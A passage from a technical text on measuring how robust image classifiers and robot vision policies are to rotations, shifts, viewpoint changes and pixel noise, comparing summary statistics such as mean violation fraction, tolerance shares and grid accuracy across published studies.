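
| Summary | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fraction | 10% | 10% |
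| Share of images above a tolerance of 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Share of images above a tolerance of 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Share of images with any failure | 100% | 10% |

All these numbers come from a single curve. Let $S(\tau)$ be the share of images whose fraction exceeds $\tau$. The share with any failure is $S(0)$, apart from failures too isolated to have any probability. The mean is the area under the curve,

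$$\bar v = \int_0^1 S(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

because an image with fraction $v$ counts towards $S(\tau)$ for every $\tau$ from 0 to $v$. If one network's curve lies below another's everywhere, that network is better by all three summaries. If the curves cross, as they do for D and E at 10%, the winner depends on the summary.

The mean is the probability of an error when a network sees a random image once, at a random setting. It suits a camera in an ordinary environment, but it doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in the same images. The share of images above a tolerance does, so it is the better choice when every object has to meet a standard. A sorting machine that uses network E and sees the same few hundred products all day will get a tenth of them wrong every time. If an attacker can study the network and choose the setting, only the share of images with any failure matters.

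There is also an intermediate case, in which an attacker gets $k$ blind tries, or a camera sees an object $k$ times at independent settings. For $M$ images, the share that the network gets right every time is on average

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (1 - v_i)^k.$$

For $k = 1$ this is random accuracy, and as $k$ grows it approaches the share of images with a fraction of zero.

The mean is the cheapest of the three to estimate. With $n$ random settings for each of $M$ randomly chosen images, the variance of the estimate is

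$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\operatorname{Var}(v) + \frac{E[v(1-v)]}{n}\right).$$

One draw per image is therefore enough if there are many images. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for both D and E. Ten draws per image would reduce it to 0.1 for D but leave it unchanged for E, whose uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of images. The other two summaries need many draws per image, because we have to decide which side of a limit each image falls on.

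### How unevenly the failures are spread

Engstrom and colleagues tested combined rotations and shifts in 2017. They measured both extremes and an intermediate value, the accuracy on the worst of ten random settings per image. The table also shows what we calculate that accuracy would be if every image had the same violation fraction.

| Standard network | Unchanged images | Random | Worst of ten, if all fractions were equal | Worst of ten, measured | Grid |
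|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 55.2% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 0.7% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 1.0% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

If the fraction $v$ were the same for every CIFAR-10 image, the result would be $0.6093^{10}$, or 0.7%. This is the lowest possible value for the given mean, because $(1-v)^{10}$ is a convex function of $v$. The highest is 60.93%, which would occur if every image failed either always or never. The measured 20.13% lies about a third of the way between these limits, so some images fail far more often than others, but some fail only part of the time.

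On ImageNet, the measured value is three quarters of the way up, probably partly because the network gets 24% of the images wrong before any transformation, and many of those will stay wrong at every setting. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks have nearly the same mean fraction, 39% and 37%, but the CIFAR-10 network is right at every grid point for 2.8% of images and the ImageNet network for 31.4%.

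Engstrom and colleagues also plotted a version of the curve $S(\tau)$ using only images that the network classifies correctly when unchanged. On MNIST, about 10% of these images failed at a fifth or more of the grid points. Roughly 74% of all MNIST images failed at one or more grid points, so most of the vulnerable digits failed at fewer than a fifth of them.

The failing angles for 50 random images from each collection were scattered, so averaging the smallest failing angle over images can't replace these summaries.

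Testing one transformation at a time also overstates robustness. The CIFAR-10 network classified 24.71% of images correctly at every tested rotation, but only 2.80% at every tested combination of rotation and shift. About 22% of the images were therefore classified correctly under every tested rotation alone but misclassified under some combination of rotation and shift.

### When two networks change places

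Engstrom and colleagues tested a second CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained against worst-case pixel changes. Which of the two is more robust to combined rotations and shifts depends on the number of tries:

| CIFAR-10 network | Unchanged images | Random | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| Trained against pixel changes | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

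The standard network is better at a single random setting, the two networks are about equal after ten random settings, and the other network is better over the whole grid. With 10,000 test images, chance variation is around half a percentage point for random accuracy and less for grid accuracy, which is too small to explain the reversal. The standard network's curve has a smaller area under it but is higher at zero.

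The reversal doesn't always occur. The standard network did better on both summaries when only rotation or only shift varied, and also on MNIST, where its grid accuracy was 26.0%, compared with 1.2% for the network trained against pixel changes.

In a second case, from 2022, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 35°. They compared an ordinary network with one trained against pixel attacks and one trained against changes that are small according to a model of human perception.

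| Training | Grid | Random | Certified at a tolerance of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 76.8% | 32.0% |
| Against pixel attacks | 16.5% | 74.5% | 15.4% |
| Against perceptually small changes | 16.7% | 55.9% | 12.9% |

The ordinary network has by far the highest grid accuracy, and the two specially trained networks are tied. The network trained against pixel attacks almost matches the ordinary one on random accuracy, but the other specially trained network is far behind, with a mean fraction of 44%. A buyer who expects random camera tilts and looks only at grid accuracy would see no reason to prefer the network trained against pixel attacks to the other specially trained one.

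The last column understates the share of images within the tolerance. An image that the network classifies correctly at every grid point will almost always have a fraction below 5%, so the certified share should be at least as high as grid accuracy. For both specially trained networks, the certified share is lower because PRoA also counts a draw against the network when the scores move a lot without changing the answer.

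The order of the networks changes again with the transformation, so a single robustness score averaged over transformations would hide these differences. Under blurring, the ordinary network had a random accuracy of 18.1%, compared with 42.9% for the one trained against pixel attacks. Among four ImageNet networks, a vision transformer had the lowest certified share for rotation (41%) and the highest for blurring (30%), while a ResNet had the highest for rotation (54%) but only 17% for blurring.

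### Images that are weak in every network

In 2020, Zhong and colleagues studied which images fail. They computed neighbour accuracy ($1 - v$, estimated from random rotations and shifts) for three network designs on each of three image collections. On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test images had a neighbour accuracy below 75%, and 20% were below 50%, so $S(25\%)$ was about 42% and $S(50\%)$ was about 20%.

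The same images tended to be weak in all three networks. Neighbour accuracy differed by less than 20 percentage points between any two networks for 60% of the CIFAR-10 images and 81% of the images of house numbers photographed from the street. Anyone comparing two networks should therefore test both on the same images and take the difference for each image. Otherwise one network may score higher because it was tested on easier images.

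Weak images also tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. To measure this, Zhong and colleagues took the values in each network's second-to-last layer as coordinates and computed a centre for each class. They divided each image's distance from its own class centre by its distance from the nearest other centre. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.80 for images with a neighbour accuracy below 75% and 0.56 for the others. With the cut-off at 50%, the average was 0.96 for images below it and 0.58 for the others, so the weakest images were, on average, almost as close to another class's centre as to their own.

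Some of this result follows automatically from that network misclassifying 9.4% of the images even when they are upright. Those images could make up a large part of the group below 50%. The result is more interesting for images that the network classifies correctly when upright, but the averages don't separate the two kinds.

Confidence on the upright image is a poor guide to weakness. On one CIFAR-10 network, low confidence identified only 1,218 of about 5,000 weak images. Zhong and colleagues did much better by running the network on 15 random rotations and shifts of each image and computing $\sum_k q_k^2$, where $q_k$ is the share of copies assigned to class $k$. A low value means the answers are spread over several classes. With a threshold set on labelled training images, this method identified 4,714 weak images with 257 false alarms. The images being checked need no labels, but the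 method can't detect an image to which the network always gives the same wrong answer.

### One-pixel shifts from 2018 to 2024

Azulay and Weiss reported in 2018 that shifting an image by one pixel changed a network's answer for up to 30% of ImageNet pictures, but their results depended heavily on the test. In one version, they cut a square window out of a photograph and moved the window diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank the whole photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. For a ResNet-50 from PyTorch, the top class changed for 6.1% of images in the first version and 20% in the second. For a ResNet-50 from Keras, the figures were 14% and 29%.

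They identify subsampling as the cause. Many layers keep only every second value in each direction, so a one-pixel shift changes which values are kept. When they attached classifiers to the early layers of these networks, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the classifiers' outputs, and the percentage rose with depth.

Shifman and Weiss repeated the moving-window test in 2024 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with newer networks and with both a random and a worst-case summary:

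| Network | Accuracy | Class changes after a random one-pixel shift | Some one-pixel shift changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The 5.5% for ResNet-50 is close to the 6.1% from 2018, so the drop from "30%" mostly reflects a more realistic test. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are a real improvement, with less than half as many changes as ResNet-50. Scale alone doesn't explain this, since OpenCLIP learned from about two billion images and did no better than ResNet-50. That comparison isn't exact, because OpenCLIP's class came from matching the image to similar labelled images, while the other networks used a trained final layer. AFC, whose design makes it immune to cyclic shifts, is the most stable but less accurate than the two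 large networks.

Shifman and Weiss also report that one-pixel shifts cause a significant change for about 40% of images in OpenCLIP and DINOv2. This figure counts changes in the closest matching image, not in the predicted class. They used each network's internal representation of an image to find the most similar one among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted a change if at least one one-pixel shift led to a different match. A random shift changed the match for 15% to 18% of images.

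Their remedy is to score the content of every possible smaller window with a fixed formula, then run the network on the highest-scoring one. A shifted photograph contains nearly all the same windows, so the choice usually stays the same. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of images with a harmful one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

### Newer networks under random pixel noise

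*PRBench* (2025) is the largest comparison using such summaries, with 229 trained networks on seven image collections. It varies pixels independently, so it measures shares of the pixel box and doesn't show how these networks handle rotation or lighting. For rotation, Cohen and colleagues certified in 2026 that the share of CIFAR-10 images with no failure within ±10° is between 65% and 74% for one small network.

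*PRBench* shows that the summaries still disagree sharply on modern networks. Its largest vision transformer, after ordinary training, correctly classified 98.46% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, flipped the output for those images 0.7% of the time on average, and for 96.3% of the images at most 1% of the changes did so. A standard set of attacks that searched the same range of changes found a failure for every image.

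Larger networks have improved much more in mean accuracy than in worst-case accuracy. The transformer was right on 88% of copies with noise of up to 0.12, compared with 47% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, but both scored zero against the attacks.

The figures for a tolerance of 1% are imprecise because they use only 100 draws per image. An image passes if at most one draw fails, so an image with a true failure fraction of 2% still passes 40% of the time.

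The main conclusion of *PRBench* is that training against worst-case pixel changes improves the probabilistic measures "for free", and usually more than training aimed at them. That depends on which images count. *PRBench* computes both probabilistic summaries only over images that the network gets right without noise. The third column below multiplies the first two, which counts the other images as failures:

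| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, noise up to 0.03 | Right without noise | Of these, within a tolerance of 1% | Share of all images | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Training on random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| Training to a tolerance | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| Training against worst-case changes | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

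Under mild noise, worst-case training drops from first place to last when we count the images that were wrong to begin with, because it makes correct answers more stable but produces fewer of them. A user who cares about correct answers under mild noise would therefore choose the network trained on random noise. At the stronger noise level of 0.12, worst-case training ranks first by the mean whether or not we count those images.

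*PRBench* leaves out images that the network misclassifies, arguing that a network that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is a good reason not to count these images as successes. But one of the paper's sources says their robustness should be zero, which would mean counting them as failures instead of leaving them out.

The same choice affects the comparison between Engstrom and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks. If we divide random accuracy by accuracy on unchanged images, the standard network keeps about 66% of its correct answers and the one trained against pixel changes keeps about 73%. Both figures are slight overestimates, because a few images are classified correctly only after a transformation. The standard network's lead in random accuracy therefore comes from classifying more of the unchanged images correctly.

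A third convention compares each answer with the network's original answer, and it seems to have affected the results of Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend. For changes in colour saturation, they certified 96.4% of images for the ordinary network at a tolerance of 5%, although its grid accuracy was 92.3%. If certified images had to be correct at 95% of settings, random accuracy would be at least 92.3% + 0.95 × 4.1%, or 96.2%, but they measured 93.9%. Unless the columns cover different images, the network must consistently give a wrong answer for some of the certified images.

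### Training to a tolerance

Ordinary training on randomly transformed images minimises the average loss, while worst-case training minimises the highest loss. *Probabilistically robust learning*, covered in a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, lies between the two and aims to make a network correct on all but a fraction $\rho$ of the changes to each image.

We can't train on the violation fraction directly, because a tiny adjustment to the network's weights usually leaves the count of failures unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The method instead minimises the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the changes, known in finance as the *conditional value at risk*. If $\ell$ is the loss at a random setting, this average equals

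$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell) = \min_\alpha \left( \alpha + \frac{E[\max(\ell - \alpha, 0)]}{\rho} \right).$$

One summary is the mean of the highest fraction $\rho$ of an image's losses. With 20 draws per image and $\rho = 10\%$, it is the mean of the two highest losses. At $\rho = 100\%$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

The usual loss is $-\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With this loss, if the average over the worst share $\rho$ of the settings is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, then the violation fraction is below $\rho$. Whenever the network is wrong, another class has at least as high a probability as the correct one, so $p_c$ is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least $\ln 2$. If a share $\rho$ of the settings failed, the worst share $\rho$ would therefore have an average loss of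 at least $\ln 2$. In practice this holds only approximately, since 20 draws give a rough estimate of the average.

Engstrom and colleagues used what amounts to the same rule for rotations and shifts. For each training image they drew ten settings and trained on the one with the highest loss, which is the formula above with ten draws and $\rho = 10\%$. They compared it with training on a single random setting:

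| Collection and training | Unchanged images | Random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one random setting | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, one random setting | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, training on a single random setting already removes most of the mean fraction, and training on the worst of ten mainly helps images that still have a few failures. On ImageNet, the worst of ten is better by every measure and does not reduce accuracy on unchanged images. Training on the worst of ten takes about six times as long. A majority vote over random transformations at test time raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy further, from 71.2% to 81.5% for a network trained on a slightly wider range. The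 same vote cut the standard network's accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.4%.

*PRBench* reports much less favourable results for pixel noise. Training to a tolerance took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 3 seconds for training on random noise, and in the ResNet-18 comparison it did worse both without noise and within the tolerance. One plausible reason is that random draws from a pixel box look much alike, so the worst two of 20 are hardly worse than the rest. Random rotations vary widely, so picking out the worst of them gives the network something new to learn.

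One advantage of training to a tolerance in *PRBench* is that its probabilistic score fell by only 3.9 percentage points between training and test images, compared with 11.4 for worst-case training. A newer hybrid, AT-PR, runs several attacks on each image and trains on the failure with the largest failing region around it, since removing that region should reduce the failing fraction most. A ResNet-18 trained this way classified 86.4% of noise-free images correctly, and 98.2% of those were within the 1% tolerance, but each pass took 160 seconds.

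### What another team needs to repeat the measurement

Published figures often leave out something that changes the result by more than the difference between the networks. To reproduce a violation fraction, another team needs to know:

- *The transformation*, including interpolation, borders, clipping and the order of operations.
- *The parameter box and the distribution.* Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend give the range for hue as ±90° in their results table and ±60° in their appendix, and for saturation as ±30% and ±50%.
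- *What counts as a violation*, and whether images that are wrong before any transformation count as failures, count as successes if the answer stays the same, or drop out.
- *The images*, and the accuracy on them without transformation. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend list 99.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where *PRBench* measured 94.9%. The higher figure may come from training images.
- *The exact network.* As Azulay and Weiss found, two copies of ResNet-50 from different libraries can differ by a factor of two. A comparison of training methods also needs several networks per method, since chance plays a part in training.
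- *The search*, meaning the number of random draws or the values on the grid, the random seed, and the confidence level.

The team should also publish the number of failures and draws for each image. Readers can then calculate the mean failure rate, the share of images with a failure rate above any given tolerance, and the expected result of ten random tries. They can also compare two networks image by image. The team should list grid search results separately, because random draws can miss the rare failures that an attacker would look for.

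## Failures the fraction does not count

A network with a low violation fraction can still fail often or badly in use. Objects can turn in depth, which rotating a flat image does not imitate, and small pixel errors occur in addition to every transformation. A camera may stay for hours at a setting that is rare in the test, and some wrong answers do far more harm than others.

### Objects that turn in three dimensions

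Rotating a photograph of a bus does not show the roof or the far side of the bus. Testing those views takes a three-dimensional model and software that renders it from any angle. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) did this with 30 models of vehicles and street objects and the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3. In ordinary upright views, the network labelled 83% of the renderings correctly. In random positions and orientations, it classified the median object correctly 3.09% of the time, which is a violation fraction of about 97%.

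That figure depends on an extremely wide range of parameters. The objects turned through the full circle about all three axes and could be so far away that they looked tiny. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Their second test is more informative. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the network got right, drew 100 new values for a single angle, and noted the smallest change that caused an error. This change was typically 8.02° for tipping the object forwards or backwards (pitch), 9.17° for roll and 10.31° for yaw.

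These are medians, and the true smallest changes may be smaller still, because a hundred draws over a full circle can miss a nearer failure. But the starting poses were random, and the network is right only in small patches of the pose space, so many of those poses probably lay close to the edge of a patch. An ordinary front view may tolerate more than 8°.

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the safe patches are. They moved a virtual camera around 100 objects, through 360° horizontally and from 10° below the object to directly above it. From a starting viewpoint, their method grows a rectangle in these two angles, aiming for a high score for the correct class inside and a lower one just outside. They averaged the rectangles' areas and divided by the area of the whole range:

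| Network | ImageNet error | Average robust region |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 9.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.6% | 7.9% |

Inception-v3 is the most accurate of the four on photographs and has the smallest regions. Its maps contain what Hamdi and Ghanem call "traps", pockets of failure surrounded by viewpoints where the network is confident and correct.

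The search can overlook such a trap because it evaluates the network only at the corners of the rectangle and, in one variant, of a slightly larger one. But it is much faster than mapping the whole space, which would take $180^8$, or about $10^{18}$, renderings for eight parameters with 180 values each. The search takes about 205,000 renderings for 800 steps with 256 corners each. Random sampling is enough to estimate the violation fraction alone, but the rectangle also shows where it is safe to put the camera.

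Newer networks do better, though unevenly. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and networks to choose between two names for each rotated object. People with unlimited time were 98.9% accurate and the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash was 97.7% accurate, but the best of five pure image classifiers reached only 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was hard for networks because Ollikka and colleagues had chosen nearly half of the rotated images because they fooled another classifier, EfficientNet. On the other half, the best of the five scored 82%. They also cite a failure rate of 14.5% for EfficientNet over random poses, far below the 97% for Inception-v3, although the two figures come from different tests.

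Some of these errors are unavoidable. A painting seen edge-on looks like a thin line, so no network could identify it. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for viewpoints at which a small camera movement greatly changes a network's internal representation. They sorted these into *accidental* views, which hide the object's shape, and views that are rare in training data. On images from videos of everyday objects, CLIP's accuracy was 78.6% from stable viewpoints, 68.5% from rare ones and 48.4% from accidental ones. Reports of a violation fraction over viewpoints should list accidental views separately, since the original label may no longer be valid for those images.

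Averaging over objects also hides poor results on particular ones. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the image encoder DINOv3 generally ranked first, but it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands seen from extreme angles.

The largest recent performance drops come from robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the camera position, lighting and other conditions in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Three papers from August and October 2026 use the same tests: *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, *RoboSeed* and *ΔWAM*.

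| Policy | Reported in | Standard tasks | Camera moved | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | *LIBERO-Plus* | – | 56.4% | 88.7% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 65.7% | 94.9% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | – |
| Trained with one camera position | *Cross-View Action Consistency* | 91.1% | 16.8% | – |
| Trained with varied positions | *Cross-View Action Consistency* | 94.2% | 87.2% | – |

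The percentages are shares of tasks completed. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so the gap between camera and lighting doesn't prove that viewpoint is inherently harder. Still, a low violation fraction for brightness would clearly have been a poor predictor of ABot-M0's performance with a moved camera.

The last two rows suggest that the remedy is to widen the family of transformations in both training and testing. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), the performance of the policy π0.5 fell by 16 percentage points with new camera positions, while that of a policy designed for configurable cameras fell by only 0.8. But the test has to use new objects as well as new poses. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older network, on unusual poses of their 30 objects, its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but the error on seven objects it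 had not trained on was still 89.2%.

Measuring a wider family of transformations takes more work. Each object needs a realistic model, and Alcorn and colleagues kept only 30 of the roughly 100 they bought. Camera movements around a flat sign or runway are an exception, since the homographies in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* need only a photograph. Proofs also become impractical as parameters are added. With six parameters for pose and three for lighting, dividing each parameter's range into 128 parts would leave about $7 \times 10^{16}$ cells on the boundary. Random sampling is still possible, but it requires choosing a joint distribution for all nine parameters.

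### Pixel errors on top of a transformation

Even within the chosen family, a camera never produces exactly the same image as the formula, because each new photograph has its own sensor noise and compression. Engstrom and colleagues tested the worst version of this problem by letting an attacker rotate and shift an image and then change each pixel slightly. The losses in accuracy were roughly additive, so if pixel changes alone lowered a network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and rotations alone lowered it by 30, both together would lower it by about 50. If the same images were vulnerable to both and the combination did no further damage, the loss would be only 30.

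A violation fraction of zero does not rule out failures when a transformation is combined with a small pixel change outside the tested set. The fraction covers only the transformed images themselves, and the network may classify all of them correctly by margins so small that such a change would flip its output.

Suppose the correct class leads by at least 0.1 at every rotation angle, and that near each rotated image the lead changes linearly with each of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of 0.02 or −0.02. If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in its most harmful direction, the lead falls by $3{,}072 \times 0.02 \times \epsilon = 61.4\epsilon$. Where the lead is exactly 0.1, it disappears at $\epsilon = 0.0016$, less than half a step on a 256-level brightness scale. Random changes of up to the same size typically move the lead by only 0.001, so adding noise to each sampled image would not reveal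 the weakness.

A more demanding measure counts a setting as vulnerable if any image in the pixel box around the transformed image fails:

$$v_\epsilon(x) = P\big(\text{some } x' \in B_\epsilon(T(x;\theta)) \text{ gets a wrong answer}\big).$$

This measure combines a probability over the few meaningful parameters with a worst case over the pixels, so it avoids the vanishing volumes of the pixel share. At $\epsilon = 0$ it equals the ordinary violation fraction. To estimate it, we draw random settings and run both an attack and a verifier for pixel changes at each one. Suppose that out of 200 settings, the attack succeeds at 12, the verifier proves 170 safe, and 18 remain undecided. Then between 6% and 15% of the sampled settings are vulnerable. For a tolerance of 5% at 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure rule now requires 135 successful proofs instead of 135 correct answers.

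Each draw now requires a proof instead of a single evaluation of the network. If a proof takes ten seconds, 135 of them take over 22 minutes for one image. High dimension also becomes a problem again, because the verifier has to account for thousands of independent pixel changes and may leave many settings undecided.

We could instead prove whole ranges of angles at once by lowering DeepG's lower function for each pixel by $\epsilon$ and raising the upper one by $\epsilon$. The enclosure is then at least $2\epsilon$ wide however small the cells are, so some cells may never be decided. A small $\epsilon$ also covers only small errors in each pixel, so it does not cover a raindrop on the lens, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

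### Bad settings that last

A violation fraction of 1% over angles from −30° to 30° means that the failing angles add up to 0.6°. They might form a single interval, say from 7.0° to 7.6°, or 60 slivers of 0.01°, one in each degree. The effect over time depends on which it is and on how the camera moves:

| Camera | One interval of 0.6° | 60 slivers of 0.01° |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at a random angle | 1% of cameras are always wrong | 1% of cameras are always wrong |
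| Sways evenly by up to 0.5° around a random angle | 2.7% of cameras are affected, some for 60% of the time | Every camera is wrong 1% of the time |
| Drifts by 1° per hour | Wrong for 36 minutes without a break | Wrong for 36 seconds, once an hour |
| Sweeps at 10° per second | Wrong for 0.06 seconds per crossing | Wrong for 0.001 seconds, ten times a second |

The violation fraction is 1% in every case, so it is not a failure rate over time. If a camera's angle at time $t$ is $\theta(t)$, the share of a period of length $D$ that it spends at failing settings is

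$$\frac{1}{D}\int_0^D \mathbf{1}\{\theta(t) \in V(x)\}\, dt.$$

This equals $v(x)$ only if the proportion of time the camera spends at each angle matches the test distribution. A camera fixed at 7.3° is always in the failing interval.

Persistence also defeats the common safeguard of taking a majority vote over several pictures. If 1% of angles flip the output and three pictures are taken at independent angles, at least two of the three answers are wrong only 0.03% of the time. If one badly mounted camera takes all three pictures, they have the same angle, so the vote is wrong for 1% of mountings and stays wrong.

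*GS-VLA* (2026) points out that robot policies achieved success rates above 90% on LIBERO because the cameras were in the same fixed position as in training. If someone knocks such a camera out of place, it stays misplaced for every later task, so the 16.8% in the earlier table could apply to a whole day's work.

$v(x)$ describes one image at many angles, but a fixed camera usually sees many images at one angle. For such a camera, the more relevant number is $w(\theta)$, the share of images that fail at angle $\theta$. Averaging $w$ over the angles gives the same result as averaging $v$ over the images. An average of 1% could therefore come from 1% of images failing at every angle, or from all images failing in the same 0.6° band. Plotting $w(\theta)$ distinguishes these cases and needs no new evaluations if the tester has kept the angle of each draw.

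For a single image, the tester can report the shape of the violating set along with its size. With one parameter, a list of failing intervals is enough to describe the shape. ExactLine produces such a list for brightness, and cell splitting gives an approximate one for rotation. A grid with gaps of 2°, like the one Engstrom and colleagues used, can't distinguish a 0.6° interval from a much narrower one.

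With three or more parameters, the failing regions are solids, which a short list can't describe. A simple alternative is to move a small distance from each failing setting and test again. In the example, moving 0.1° from a random failing angle leads to another failure 83% of the time when the failures form a single interval, and never when they form slivers. If 1% of settings fail, 10,000 draws find about 100 failures, and testing one step in each direction adds only 200 evaluations. The result depends on the step size, which should match how far the camera typically moves between pictures.

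A recording of the camera's actual movements is better still, because the tester can replay it and find the longest run of wrong answers. The recording has to keep the settings in order. A histogram of angles is enough to correct the violation fraction for a wrong distribution, but it doesn't show whether the camera was at 7.3° once for a long time or a thousand times briefly. Recording also takes time, and it can't include accidents that haven't happened yet, such as the first time a mount comes loose.

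### Errors with unequal consequences

The violation fraction counts every wrong answer once. Suppose one network confuses two kinds of van at 1% of settings, and another mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit at 0.1%. The second has the lower fraction, but if its error does a hundred times as much harm, its expected harm is ten times as high. In general, if $h(\theta)$ is the harm done by the answer at setting $\theta$, the expected harm is

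$$\int_\Theta h(\theta)\, q(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

and the violation fraction is the special case in which $h$ is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one.

Random sampling can estimate this integral from the same draws once someone has assigned a weight to each error, but assigning the weights takes a long time when a classifier has many classes. Across random poses of Alcorn and colleagues' 30 objects, the classifier output 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels with high confidence. Choosing a few dangerous confusions and reporting a separate fraction for each is easier. These fractions will be smaller than the total, so confirming that they are low enough takes more draws.

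A fixed table of harms is inadequate when the network controls a machine, because the network's answer affects the next image. A small steering error can turn the camera towards a view that causes a larger error. A slightly wrong action may also be harmless if the next image leads the controller to correct it. The violation fraction treats the setting as drawn at random, regardless of the network's earlier answers.

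Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, follow the whole loop from image to action to next image. They test it on three simulated machines: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, an arm with two links. Instead of counting wrong answers, they compute a set that is certain to contain every state the machine can reach:

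1. Start with a range of states, such as angles from 45° to 50° for Acrobot's first link and from 10° to 13° for the second.
2. Cut the picture into its moving parts. Acrobot's first link rotates about a fixed point, and the second both rotates and moves with the end of the first.
3. Apply DeepG to each part separately, then combine the results into bounds on the complete picture.
4. Carry these bounds through the network to get a range of possible actions, and through the equations of motion to get a range of next states.
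5. Repeat from step 3 with the new range.

If no range contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for that many steps. Treating the parts separately matters because a single rotation of the whole picture cannot reproduce two links turning in different directions.

The bounds were useful for several steps ahead and then loosened, most of all for Acrobot's second link. Each range includes some states that the machine can't reach, and the next round has to allow for those too. If every round made the range 10% wider than necessary, after ten rounds it would be about 2.6 times as wide as necessary. Bounding the picture for one step took 4 to 26 seconds for 100 × 100 colour images, depending on the machine.

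Estornell and colleagues also note that the method requires a model of the machine's motion and a scene that divides cleanly into parts, which is realistic in a simulator but not yet on a road. They add that it can reject a controller that nearly always behaves well, because it is based on the worst case at every step.

For longer periods, we can treat a complete simulated run as one random draw and count the runs that end in an accident. The robot results above similarly count completed tasks rather than correct answers to single images. Under the zero-failure rule, this method requires 135 runs without an accident. At 300 images per run, that takes 40,500 evaluations of the network, plus the simulation.

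A run of 300 images with three parameters each has 900 dimensions. If the simulator draws the parameters independently for every image, the test will almost never include a long stretch at one bad angle, even if such stretches are common in use. The simulator must therefore model how each setting depends on the previous one, for example by drawing a mounting angle once per run and adding a small vibration to each image.
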